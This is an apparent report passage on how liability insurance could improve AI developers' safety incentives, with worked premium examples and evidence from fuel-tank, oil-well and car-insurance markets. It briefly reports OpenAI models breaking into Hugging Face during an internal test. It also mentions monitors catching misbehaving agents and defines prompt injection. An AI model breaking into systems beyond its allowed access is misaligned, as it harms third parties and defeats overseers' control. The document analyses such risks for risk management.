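The limit that works best for a $10 billion accident can reduce care against a smaller one. Suppose another precaution lowers the chance of a $2 billion accident by 1 percentage point. The developer could pay the $2 billion itself, so without insurance it saves the full $20 million that the precaution is worth to society. With a $6 billion limit, it saves only $10 million if t = 0.5 and nothing if t = 0. First-dollar cover weakens the incentive to prevent an accident of this size unless t = 1, when it has no effect.

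A large retention solves the problem. Suppose the developer pays the first $4 billion of any loss and the insurer pays the next $6 billion. The developer would pay for the whole $2 billion accident, so it keeps its full $20 million incentive. After a $10 billion accident, the developer would pay $4 billion and the insurer $6 billion, as under the first-dollar policy. The saving is again $70 million.

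A policy can also split every loss between the insurer and the company. *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (Ge and Zhu, 2023) models an insurer that chooses a premium and a fraction of the loss to cover, from 0 to 1, but cannot see how much effort the AI company makes. The insurer knows that the company will choose whatever effort suits it under the contract, and must offer terms good enough for the company to sign. In the paper's example, the company diagnoses COVID-19 by computer, and effort means collecting more training data. Part of the loss comes from unpredictable behavior that effort cannot remove, which would make d smaller in the formula here.

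If the insurer paid 60 per cent of every loss, it would again pay $6 billion of a $10 billion accident. The table below compares the policies at t = 0.5. Its last column covers a different kind of care, an emergency shut-off that could reduce the damage from the $10 billion accident to $6 billion without making the accident any less likely. Suppose the chance of that accident is 1 per cent a year. The figures are yearly savings in millions of dollars.

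| Policy | Preventing a $2 billion accident | Preventing a $10 billion accident | Reducing $10 billion of damage to $6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| First-dollar cover, $6 billion limit | 10 | 70 | 40 |
| 60 per cent of every loss | 14 | 70 | 28 |
| $6 billion of cover above a $4 billion retention | 20 | 70 | 20 |
| Value to society | 20 | 100 | 40 |

The retention is best at preventing small accidents but, of the three policies, worst at containing large ones. An uninsured developer gains nothing from the shut-off because it goes bankrupt whether the damage is $6 billion or $10 billion. A developer with a $4 billion retention also goes bankrupt either way, so it gains only a lower premium. With first-dollar cover, the shut-off would save the company because the insurer would pay the whole $6 billion.

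The best policy can depend on whether care reduces the probability of harm or its size. In a 2005 model where care changes the probability, Shavell found that if the state requires people to own a minimum amount before they engage in a risky activity, the best minimum is always less than the full harm. In *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, Kim and Koh reworked the model for people who can change the size of the harm instead, and found that it could be best to ban everyone who could not pay for the harm in full. Both kinds of care matter in AI. Testing a model before release mostly makes accidents less likely, while monitoring it afterwards and being able to shut it down mostly limits the damage.

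### Weil and Trout on bankruptcy

According to Trout, Weil would prefer insurance to start paying only after the developer has used up all its assets, which in the example means the $4 billion retention. The aim is to minimize moral hazard, and the logic is sound for care that prevents accidents. The developer has as much of its own money at stake as it would without insurance, so the cover cannot make it less careful, and any pass-through makes it more careful.

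The arrangement would be hard to write into a contract because a developer's assets change. If the retention stayed at $4 billion while the developer's assets fell to $2 billion, nobody would pay the part of a loss between $2 billion and $4 billion. If the policy instead set the retention equal to the developer's current assets, the developer could lower it by moving assets to an affiliated company.

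Trout replies that Weil's cover lets a large accident bankrupt the developer, whereas a policy with a small retention and a high enough limit would keep it in business. Trout argues that the choice between these designs should depend on this difference if a company's wish to survive affects its behavior much more than moral hazard does. But Trout does not say which design is better, because the research findings conflict.

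Trout relies here on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which the owners of a bankrupt company lose its future profits as well as its present assets. Suppose the developer with $4 billion also expects future profits worth $6 billion today. Bankruptcy would then cost its owners $10 billion, as much as the accident costs society, and they would take the $60 million precaution without any insurance. First-dollar cover with an $8 billion limit would save the company but reduce the precaution's value to the developer to $60 million (at t = 0.5). Weil's version would keep the threat of bankruptcy and add the incentive of a lower premium. The developer would then value the precaution at $130 million, and might spend more on safety than the safety was worth.

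A company may take less care when it is more likely to fail from lack of profit than from a lawsuit. Suppose spending $60 million on the precaution would lower the chance of a ruinous lawsuit by 1 percentage point but raise the chance of running out of cash by 2 points. Owners whose priority is to keep the company in business would skip it. Evans and Gilpatric find that in such cases companies take even less care than judgment-proofness alone would predict. Trout cites other research in which financially distressed firms had less safe products or more workplace injuries.

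Evans and Gilpatric doubt that insurance would help and would rather require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. Trout objects that if a company must close when its assets fall below some threshold, raising the threshold brings it closer to closing. Trout also disputes their claim that insurance delays the cost of liability. Insurance turns an uncertain large cost into regular smaller ones, so the company pays some of it earlier and some of it later. The premiums might strain a struggling start-up further, or the cover might make its finances easier to manage.

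So Weil's design looks better for a profitable developer with a valuable future than for a start-up that is quickly spending its cash. Even this conclusion is tentative, because Evans and Gilpatric assume that a company's profits cluster around one likely value. They acknowledge that a company making a major product launch may face either success or failure, with little in between. Many AI start-ups fit that description, and for them care may rise and fall as assets increase.

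### Care that costs money

In 1990 the economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out that being judgment-proof can also encourage care, because having few assets can act as a subsidy for spending on safety. If a company would lose everything in an accident, any money it had already spent on safety would otherwise have gone to the victims, so the company bears the cost of that safety only if no accident happens. In theory, it might even take too much care.

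Shavell's model avoids this by treating care as effort that does not use up money, as MacMinn (2002) also notes in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*. That assumption fits a careful driver better than an AI developer, whose precautions consist largely of spending on salaries and computing.

For rare accidents, however, the subsidy is tiny. After taking the precaution, the uninsured developer has a 1 per cent chance of the accident, so the $60 million costs it $59.4 million on average and still saves it only $40 million. Beard's effect would change its decision only if the chance of an accident remained above one in three after the precaution. Trout adds that the effect applies only to spending that makes accidents less likely, not to spending that makes them less severe.

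### Competition and overconfidence

The formula compares the cost of a precaution with the damages it prevents, but an AI developer may worry more about the delay it causes. Suppose the $60 million precaution also delayed a release by six weeks, and the developer expected to lose $500 million of business to rivals as a result. The precaution would then cost the developer $560 million and, even with full cover and perfect pass-through, save it only $100 million, so the developer would not take it under any policy limit. The delay may cost society much less than $500 million, because most of the business that one developer loses goes to another.

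Trout argues that AI companies are in a race of this kind, and that it distorts some kinds of safety work more than others. Competition encourages a company to stop its chatbot from making things up, because customers notice, but offers little reward for preventing a disaster that may never happen. Insurance premiums cannot correct this on their own, since a premium that accurately reflects the risk leaves the developer with the same choice between safety and speed. An insurer would have to do something else, such as refuse to cover a developer that skips the precaution.

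Trout's evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks is suggestive. It includes news reports from 2024 and 2025 that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or did them only after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on the control of superhuman AI. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70 per cent said that safety research should have more priority. Fewer respondents chose "much more" when the question listed biased AI among its examples, which Trout takes as a sign that the neglect mainly concerns catastrophes. However, researchers' opinions about priorities don't show how much companies spend on safety.

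Overconfidence also changes the calculation, because a developer acts on the risk it perceives. Suppose the founder thinks the precaution lowers the chance of the $10 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points, when it actually lowers it by 1 point. Without insurance, the founder expects the precaution to save only $4 million. An insurer that knew the true figure would still base its premium cut on it, and the founder would notice that cut whatever they believed about the danger. With t = 0.5, the founder would expect to save $34 million at a $6 billion limit and $50 million at full cover. The limit that gives the strongest incentive to take care rises from $6 billion to $10 billion, because the founder's own assets now add little to that incentive.

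Trout gives several reasons to expect overconfidence in this industry. People often treat very small probabilities as zero. Venture capital rewards founders who take large risks in pursuit of rapid growth. The industry may also face a version of the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Similarly, the developer willing to build the most powerful system fastest is probably one that has underestimated the danger. Companies may never get the chance to correct their misjudgments of rare accidents, as they soon do with frequent ones.

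An insurer can correct the founder's mistake only if it estimates the risk better than the founder does, and Trout accepts that the lack of accident data makes this hard for insurers too. But assessing rare losses is their business, and regulators check whether they could survive such losses. Founders who underestimate the risk are also likely to buy too little insurance, so those who most need the correction may never deal with an insurer.

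### How much judgment-proofness matters for large developers

Trout once considered judgment-proofness the main problem. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) called it "extreme" and argued that few if any parties could be held to account after a catastrophe. By December 2025, Trout ranked it below the race for market share and the other distortions for large developers, and described this conclusion as a surprise.

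One reason is that the $20 billion insurers might conceivably cover is not very large compared with what the biggest developers own. The formula supports this. Anthropic could pay such a sum from its cash, so it already has the whole loss at stake, and first-dollar insurance could only weaken its incentive to take care or leave it unchanged. Smaller start-ups could not pay such a sum, and Trout still expects insurance to improve their incentives.

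Trout also asks whether Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave very differently if the law made OpenAI and xAI keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. Trout's gut feeling is that they would not, and therefore that something other than a shortage of assets must be driving their decisions. This is only an intuition about two people, and if they would not change their behavior, that may be partly because they think an accident is unlikely. That explanation would still fit Trout's ranking, which places overconfidence among the problems above judgment-proofness.

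The ranking holds less well for losses far above $20 billion. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that no single company could pay for a sufficiently large catastrophe, and cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Anthropic's $131 billion of cash would cover less than 1 per cent of that, even with $20 billion of insurance added. Every developer is judgment-proof for a disaster on this scale, and no available limit changes that much. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages, which exceed the harm a victim suffered, for smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends such damages for uninsurable risks, together with compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI.

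## How insurers price, inspect and set conditions

To charge careful developers lower premiums, an insurer has to find out how careful each developer is. It can also control conduct directly by refusing to cover a developer that hasn't adopted a particular safeguard.

Suppose the developer of the warehouse agent applies for its $5 million policy a year before the accident. Insurers could use both methods at several points between application and renewal, although few yet do everything described below.

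### The application

Insurers usually begin with a questionnaire. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), AIUC's report on insuring AI agents, recommends asking what safeguards the system has, how well the company's staff understand AI and how the company oversees the system. For the warehouse agent, an insurer would want to know whose model it runs on, whether it can install an update without a person's approval, and how quickly someone could reverse a faulty update.

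Companies applying for insurance want a low premium, and underwriters may be too ready to believe their answers. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey of businesses, only one in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Underwriters may have picked the better-run companies, but Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap.

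Many insurers don't seem to ask about AI. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research institute RAND spent much of 2026 reading insurers' regulatory filings and concluded that most of the market has declared no position on AI, according to Hinton (2026), *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. If such an insurer ignores AI when it sets the premium, its pass-through for every AI precaution is 0, so no precaution lowers the premium.

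### Testing the agent

An insurer can check some of the answers by testing the agent. Trout points out that red teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, is much cheaper for AI than for a nuclear plant. The insurer could run the agent on a copy of the warehouse software to see whether it ever switches off an alarm.

Tests are better at measuring common failures than rare ones. If the agent installed 3,000 random test updates without a mistake, the insurer could be about 95 per cent confident that it makes fewer than one mistake per 1,000 updates. If it installed 100,000 updates a year, it could still make nearly 100 mistakes. Testers can learn more by focusing on dangerous cases, such as updates that touch alarm settings, but they have to think of those cases first.

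Even imperfect tests can separate careful developers from careless ones. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from several companies' models. The models were about equally capable, but the results varied widely, apparently because the companies had installed different safeguards.

An insurer that cannot tell careful developers from careless ones may lose the careful ones. Suppose the careful half of applicants each have a 0.5 per cent chance of a $5 million claim and the careless half each have a 1.5 per cent chance. If the insurer charges everyone the average expected loss of $50,000, the careful applicants pay twice their own expected loss of $25,000 and may leave. The insurer then keeps the careless applicants, whose expected loss is $75,000 each.

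### Building the premium

A premium has to cover the claims the insurer expects, its costs and profit, and the risk that its estimate is wrong or that many claims arrive together. The charge for that risk, called the uncertainty loading, pays the return investors expect on the capital the insurer holds for bad years.

The insurer expects to pay $50,000 a year in claims against the warehouse developer. Suppose it backs the policy with $250,000 of capital, on which its investors want 8 per cent a year above what the money earns in safe assets. The loading is then $20,000. Adding $30,000 for costs and profit brings the premium to $100,000. Expected claims are half the premium, within the 40 to 60 per cent that Trout gives as a typical target.

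If the developer required a person to approve every update that touches an alarm, it would cost $150,000 a year and halve the chance of the accident. The accident does $40 million of damage, so the precaution is worth $200,000 a year to society. It also lowers the insurer's expected loss by $25,000.

| How the insurer treats the precaution | Premium | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | $100,000 | 0 |
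| Gives a standard 10 per cent discount | $90,000 | 0.4 |
| Deducts the full fall in its expected loss | $75,000 | 1 |

Even with the full discount, the developer would not pay for the approval step. It stands to lose about $20 million of its own in the accident, so halving the chance saves it $100,000 a year on average. The discount raises the saving to $125,000, which is less than the step costs. With a $20 million limit, a full discount would be worth $100,000, bringing the total saving to $200,000, and the developer would pay for the step.

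Trout gives typical premiums for cyber and tech E&O cover as a share of the policy limit. Trout's rate for catastrophic AI cover comes from conversations with insurers about what they might charge if a law required such cover.

| Cover | Yearly rate | Premium for a $5 million limit | Premium for a $300 million limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.05–0.5% | $2,500–$25,000 | $150,000–$1.5 million |
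| Tech E&O | 0.3–3% | $15,000–$150,000 | $900,000–$9 million |
| Catastrophic AI | About 6–10% | $300,000–$500,000 | $18 million–$30 million |

The example's $100,000 premium is 2 per cent of the limit, well within the range for tech E&O. The last column applies the same rates to a much larger policy. This probably overstates the cost of cyber and tech E&O cover, because the top layers of a tower pay out less often than the bottom ones.

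Insurers may charge a high rate for catastrophic cover even if they think a catastrophe is unlikely, because they need enough capital to pay many claims at once. In the earlier example of 1,000 businesses with $5 million policies, the insurer needs about $50 million of capital beyond its expected claims if accidents are independent. At an 8 per cent return on that capital, this adds $4,000 to each premium. If one defect would cause all 1,000 businesses to claim their full limits at once, the insurer needs $4.95 billion, which adds $396,000 to each premium. The expected loss per policy is $50,000 in both cases, but the premium before other costs rises from about 1 per cent of the limit to nearly 9 per cent.

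A premium of this kind also gives a business little reason to take care, because most of it covers the risk of a shared defect, which the business can do little to reduce except by switching to another model.

### Past claims and models of accidents

Actuaries normally estimate expected losses from past claims, assuming that the future will resemble the past. Insurers also build causal models of how a loss would happen. For example, they use the physics of storms to estimate hurricane damage and maps of computer networks to estimate losses from cyberattacks.

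A causal model of the warehouse accident could be quite simple. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 updates a year that touch an alarm, and one in 1,000 contains a serious fault. If the developer's checks miss 10 per cent of faults, and warehouse staff fail to notice 10 per cent of those in time, the chance of spoiled stock is about 1 per cent a year. If human approval reduces the share of faults that the checks miss to 5 per cent, the chance falls to 0.5 per cent. The insurer can therefore price the precaution before anyone has had an accident, although most of these numbers would be guesses. An insurer that relied on claims would have to wait until enough developers had tried the precaution.

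*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes that insurers set prices based on what an agent can read, delete or run, how far the damage could spread, and how easily someone could undo it. The researchers compared these categories with 10,037 past cyber incidents, and all but one fitted at least one category. That shows the list is fairly complete, but the paper does not estimate how often AI agents will cause claims.

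Past claims are a particularly poor guide to AI because the technology changes so quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can finish alone is doubling about every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold during a one-year policy and about 500-fold during a claim that takes three years to settle. A causal model also goes out of date, but an insurer can rerun its tests on each new version. Insurers have priced risks with few past losses before, most notably nuclear power.

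### The first loss data

Some loss data do exist. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits. Deepfakes and copyright feature heavily, while businesses that deploy AI barely appear. A company like Anthropic, which has already paid to settle a copyright suit, could learn something about its own risks from these data, but the maker of the warehouse agent would learn much less.

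An insurer needs to know how often insured companies have accidents and how much each accident costs. A count of 713 incidents doesn't give a rate unless the insurer also knows how many systems were in use. Lawsuits don't reliably show what accidents cost, because courts may dismiss them or the parties may settle for a sum they keep secret.

Recorded AI incidents also differ from the disputes that reach court. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compared an AI incident database with US federal court opinions. Failures and limitations of AI systems made up 26 per cent of the incidents but had no clear counterpart in the opinions. Discrimination and unequal performance made up about 15 per cent of incidents, while similar topics made up under 5 per cent of opinions. An insurer that priced liability cover from incident counts could badly overcharge for some risks and undercharge for others.

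Lawsuits over AI are increasing. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) cites a Gallagher Re finding that American lawsuits over generative AI rose by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025. But generative AI was hardly a consumer product in 2021, so the starting number was presumably small. Totals also depend on what researchers include. Trout and colleagues cite a count of about 800 AI-related suits by American consumers in 2025 alone, compared with 249 in the study Sellers describes.

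Insurers could learn more by pooling their claims data, and American antitrust law allows it. Trout and colleagues say competition often stops them, because an insurer with private data can price risks that its rivals cannot. They argue that such data lose their value within months in AI, so insurers should lose less by sharing them. Developers also have reasons for secrecy, and Trout and colleagues expect them to disclose embarrassing near misses only if the law requires it.

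### Standards and audits

A common standard saves each insurer from designing its own inspection. Trout and colleagues want standards that require specific safeguards, records and regular tests, with independent auditors to check compliance. Their model is Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers founded in 1894 to address fire hazards from electrical equipment. An insurer could refuse to cover developers without a certificate, which would control their conduct directly, or charge certified developers less, which would raise the pass-through.

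AIUC publishes its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and sells insurance alongside it, so it gains when buyers trust the standard. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers have better incentives than ordinary auditors because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. They say that, by some estimates, more than 500 firms in Britain offer AI assurance services, but that few if any are certified by the national accreditation body.

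That argument applies to whoever pays the claims. Some start-ups, such as Armilla, sell policies that larger insurers back. The more of each loss the larger insurers carry, the less a lax audit costs the start-up.

It will take a long time to learn whether these audits predict large losses. Suppose developers that pass have a 1 per cent chance of a major claim each year and the others have a 2 per cent chance. A researcher would need about 2,300 developers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference within a year, and by then both the standard and the agents would have changed. Researchers could get results sooner by studying small, frequent claims, but a developer that rarely pays out for a chatbot's wrong answers might still be careless about agents that can shut down machinery.

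### Evaluators inside the largest developers

OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to let outsiders see more than an insurer normally would. Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

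These evaluators could check facts that a questionnaire cannot confirm, such as whether staff finished safety tests before a release, whether the company's monitors caught agents that misbehaved, and how managers responded to worrying results. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an insurer would want to know whether the same weakness remained, and an evaluator with access to internal records might be able to find out.

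The confidential parts of a report may be the ones an insurer most needs. A description of an unrepaired weakness would help the insurer set a price, but it would also help an attacker. A report that appears a month after renewal is also too late to affect that year's premium. A developer could give its insurer the full report under a confidentiality agreement, and developers with good results would have a reason to do so. An insurer might then take a refusal to share the report as a bad sign. The developer's lawyers might still object to sharing it, because people suing the company could later demand the document.

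Outside auditors may help insurers somewhat. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed with the White House to hire them by 31 December 2026. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what counts as a good result. An audit of internal controls might confirm that a company follows its own procedures without showing whether those procedures prevent accidents. Neither auditors nor evaluators normally estimate what an accident would cost, so the insurer would still have to do that itself.

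### Conditions and exclusions

An insurer that cannot work out how much a safeguard is worth can still require it. Cyber insurers often insist on multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity as well as a password. Trout suggests that AI insurers could require protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads.

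Requiring a precaution can work when a premium discount is too small to persuade a developer to adopt it. With a $5 million limit, the warehouse developer would not spend $150,000 on human approval to save $125,000. It would pay for the approval step if the insurer refused to cover it otherwise and a customer that brings in $500,000 of profit a year would not deal with uninsured suppliers. This depends on other insurers making the same demand, because a competitor that wants more business might offer cover without it.

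Exclusions protect the insurer from losses it cannot price or bear. Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures at the companies that supply the underlying models. If the warehouse agent ran on another company's model and a defect in that model switched off the alarms, the agent's developer would have no cover. An exclusion removes the moral hazard, but it also removes the insurer's financial reason to help prevent that kind of accident.

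To enforce such an exclusion, an insurer has to show where the fault began. AI agents often fail without crashing and keep producing plausible but wrong work. The insurer may therefore require detailed logs, which also help the developer notice and fix problems.

### Between the policy's start and its renewal

An annual premium responds slowly to changes in care. A developer that adopts human approval the day after its policy begins saves nothing on its premium until renewal. Even if the insurer gives full credit from the second year, the developer receives only two-thirds of that credit over the first three years. Likewise, a developer that drops a safeguard after an inspection may keep paying the lower price for months.

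Cyber insurers now scan many policyholders' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly form. Trout and colleagues expect AI insurers to start with frequent tests and later get data on policyholders from cloud companies and model providers. For example, OpenAI could tell an insurer how heavily a customer uses its models and whether certain safeguards are on. But no model provider can report on OpenAI itself, so an insurer covering one of the largest developers would have to get its information from the company or from people inside it.

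After an accident, the insurer can investigate and refuse to pay if the developer broke a condition of the policy. The threat of refusal encourages developers to meet these conditions, but a refusal can leave victims with less compensation. Trout and colleagues also recommend that insurers require a technical report on the cause before settling a major claim, so that they can improve their tests and prices.

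Liability insurers sometimes have a reason to keep information about an incident from the policyholder. Trout describes cases in cyber insurance where lawyers supplied by the insurer stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, because the findings might have become evidence of negligence. This can reduce what the insurer pays, but it leaves the policyholder unaware of what went wrong. Trout proposes disclosure laws and clearer rules on who is liable, which would leave less to gain from hiding the evidence.

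At renewal, an insurer can raise the premium of a developer that had a claim and reward one that did not. This works well for car insurance, where accidents are common, but a clean record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. A developer with a 1 per cent yearly chance of an accident will get through ten years without one about 90 per cent of the time, and a developer with a 2 per cent chance will do so about 82 per cent of the time. A large discount for ten clean years would therefore mostly reward luck.

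### Charging for care and charging for scale

The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will be able to set premiums according to how safe each AI company is. They expect insurers to use rough measures instead, such as a company's size, its industry and how widely it deploys its product. Trout agrees that pricing safety is difficult but thinks premiums based on these measures can still discourage excessive activity.

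Suppose the warehouse developer has $20 million of revenue and its insurer charges 0.5 per cent of that, or $100,000. If the developer doubles its sales, the premium doubles too, so it has to weigh the extra danger against the extra profit. Introducing human approval doesn't change the premium, so the pass-through for care is 0.

Revenue is a poor measure of the risk from some activities. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test that earned no revenue. A developer that gives its product away may run more risk than one with a few high-paying customers. And if customers will pay more for a safer agent, a developer whose premium is based on revenue will pay a higher premium for making its agent safer.

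Usage might be a better basis for premiums. According to an AIUC analysis in the report, AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew about four and a half times a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80 per cent over the two years, although the total number roughly quadrupled. The data are too noisy for firm conclusions, according to the report. If the pattern is real, an insurer that charges by usage should keep lowering its rate, while the premiums of one that charges a fixed yearly sum could fall far behind the growth in claims.

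### How the limit affects the insurer's effort

Suppose a $200,000 inspection would reduce a 1 per cent chance of a full-limit loss by a quarter. It would save the insurer $12,500 a year in expected claims on a policy with a $5 million limit, and $250,000 on one with a $100 million limit. The annual savings would exceed the cost of the inspection only for limits above $80 million.

Trout reports from conversations with people in the industry that policies above roughly $100 million receive disproportionate attention. The example shows why there might be such a threshold, but where it falls depends on the cost of the inspection and how much safer it makes the developer. If the insurer passed half its losses to reinsurers, it would keep only half the benefit of the inspection, and the threshold would rise to $160 million.

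A large limit may also be split into small shares among many insurers. If ten insurers each took a tenth of every loss under a $100 million policy, the inspection would save each of them only $25,000. None would pay for it alone, though they could split the cost or rely on one insurer to inspect for all of them.

An insurer can guess at the risk when a policy's limit is small, because a bad guess on a $5 million policy does little damage. Trout describes a common strategy for entering a new market, in which insurers sell limited cover, make little effort to model the risk, and wait for claims. Competing insurers may even charge too little at first to win customers and gather data. A bad guess on a $2 billion policy could ruin many insurers, so they would have to study the risk first or decline it.

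Insurers might well decline to offer catastrophic AI cover. If a law required it, Trout expects that a few insurers might offer limits of a few hundred million dollars at high prices, but that limits much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. On these rough figures, limits between about $100 million and $500 million are large enough to hold an insurer's attention and small enough that it might still sell the policy. Trout and colleagues think that cover for AI agents could reach billions of dollars per company by 2030, but only if insurers cooperate on data and standards. Most of that forecast concerns businesses that build on or use other companies' models, and they expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for disasters above $50 billion.

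## What other insured industries show

Insurers can price risks, inspect policyholders and set conditions, but this may not reduce accidents. The effect is hard to measure because companies usually choose whether to insure. If insured companies have more accidents, insurance may have made them careless, or the riskiest companies may have been most eager to buy it. The most convincing studies examine a change in the law that made many companies buy insurance at once.

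### Fuel tanks: the same cover at different prices

In the late 1980s, federal rules began requiring owners of underground fuel tanks, most of them gas stations, to have $1 million of coverage for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to provide it, paid for mainly by a fuel tax. Owners paid a flat fee, typically about $100 per tank each year, regardless of the tank's age. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance.

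Private premiums depended on the tank's age and construction. The insurer Zurich charged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank over 35 years old. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) calculate in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* that an owner with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 by replacing them a year early, against an added cost of roughly $2,700 for doing the work sooner. The required cover was about the same under both systems, so Michigan's change mostly made premiums reflect risk more closely, with little change to the limit.

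| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere because federal technical standards were also getting stricter. Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's, and Yin and colleagues estimate that this difference amounted to about 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years and saved $400 million in cleanup costs. Their estimate assumes that without private insurance, Michigan's rate would have fallen by the same number of leaks per 100 sites as Illinois's. If it would have fallen by the same percentage instead, private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks. The lower figure is at least as plausible because Michigan began with older tanks and more leaks, and it is still a large effect.

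Owners seem to have reduced leaks mainly by removing or replacing old tanks sooner. Stations closed at about the same rate in Michigan as in Illinois. At sites that stayed open throughout, leaks fell from 8.08 to 3.51 per 100 in Michigan and from 6.27 to 3.72 in Illinois. Some privately insured owners may have hidden leaks to avoid a higher premium, but Yin and colleagues doubt that many did. The fine for not reporting a leak was $11,000 a day, and an inspector or a buyer of the site would probably have found the leak eventually.

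The study compares two kinds of insurance, so it cannot show whether privately insured owners were more careful than uninsured ones would have been. Many stations were small businesses that could not have paid the damages from a serious leak. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, find that fines alone do not make such firms careful enough.

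### Oil wells: cover for what a bankrupt firm cannot pay

Oil and gas producers are supposed to seal their wells with cement when production ends, because an unsealed well can contaminate groundwater. Some producers in Texas went out of business and left the job to the state. A 2001 Texas law required every producer to have a bond, which most bought from an insurer. If a producer failed and left environmental costs behind, the insurer would pay the state up to the amount of the bond.

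The bonds were small. A producer could cover up to ten wells with a $25,000 bond, and the largest producers needed $250,000. The 2015 version of the study, part of Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, reports that premiums are typically 1 to 2.5 per cent of the bond but can exceed 10 to 15 per cent for producers with weak finances or poor safety records. A $25,000 bond would cost $500 a year at 2 per cent and $3,750 at 15 per cent.

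Producers had to comply when they next renewed their annual license, and renewal dates were spread through the year for reasons unrelated to safety. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) used these staggered dates to separate the law's effects from those of oil prices and other events. The law caused about 6 per cent of producers to leave the industry, in addition to the roughly 10 per cent that would have left that year anyway. In all, 28 per cent of the smallest fifth of firms left, compared with 7 per cent of the largest fifth. Production by the smallest 80 per cent of firms fell by about 5 per cent, and production by the rest did not change.

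The environmental record improved too. According to Boomhower's online appendix, abandoned wells per lease among departing firms fell by 65 per cent. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 24 per cent, and blowouts, in which drillers lose control of a well, fell by 69 per cent. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that violations fell among small drillers but not large ones.

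The evidence on violations and blowouts is weaker than the evidence on firms leaving. Boomhower compares the years before and after the legislature passed the law, so another change at about the same time could have contributed, although the regulator's other rule changes in those two years were mostly procedural. Blowouts also fell by an estimated 51 per cent relative to neighboring Louisiana, but the margin of error extends from about 5 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. A $25,000 bond also seems unlikely to make a firm much more afraid of a blowout, which can cost tens of millions of dollars, so the departure of the worst operators may explain more of the improvement than greater fear of blowouts does.

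These bonds differ from ordinary liability insurance because an insurer that pays the state then seeks repayment from the producer. The producer's own assets stay at risk, as a developer's would under the cover Weil prefers for AI, which pays only after the developer's assets run out. Texas is probably the closest thing to a real trial of that design. The results fit the theory that a firm either takes more care or gives up the activity when it is insured, at a price that reflects its risk, against damages it could not have paid itself.

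Firms can still avoid the cost by selling their old wells. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarizes later work by Boomhower, Sarah Armitage and Catherine Hausman on wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. Idle wells that had changed owners were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed five years later, and results were especially poor for wells sold to small firms. Sealing a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, but a $25,000 bond for ten wells provides only $2,500 for each. A large AI developer might similarly leave a risky line of business to a start-up that could go bankrupt.

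### Drivers: insured and watched

Some car insurers offer discounts to drivers who let a device record how they drive. NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* describes data on more than one million customers of a large American insurer between 2012 and 2016. In *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021), Jin and Vasserman find that drivers who accepted monitoring became 30 per cent safer while it lasted. Safer drivers were also more likely to accept monitoring, which helped the insurer identify them.

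The 30 per cent figure applies only to people who agreed to monitoring, and most of the insurer's customers did not. The company had to offer large discounts to attract volunteers. Reckless drivers had good reason to refuse, and they might have improved more or less than the volunteers did. An AI insurer that offered a discount for continuous access to a developer's records might have the same trouble.

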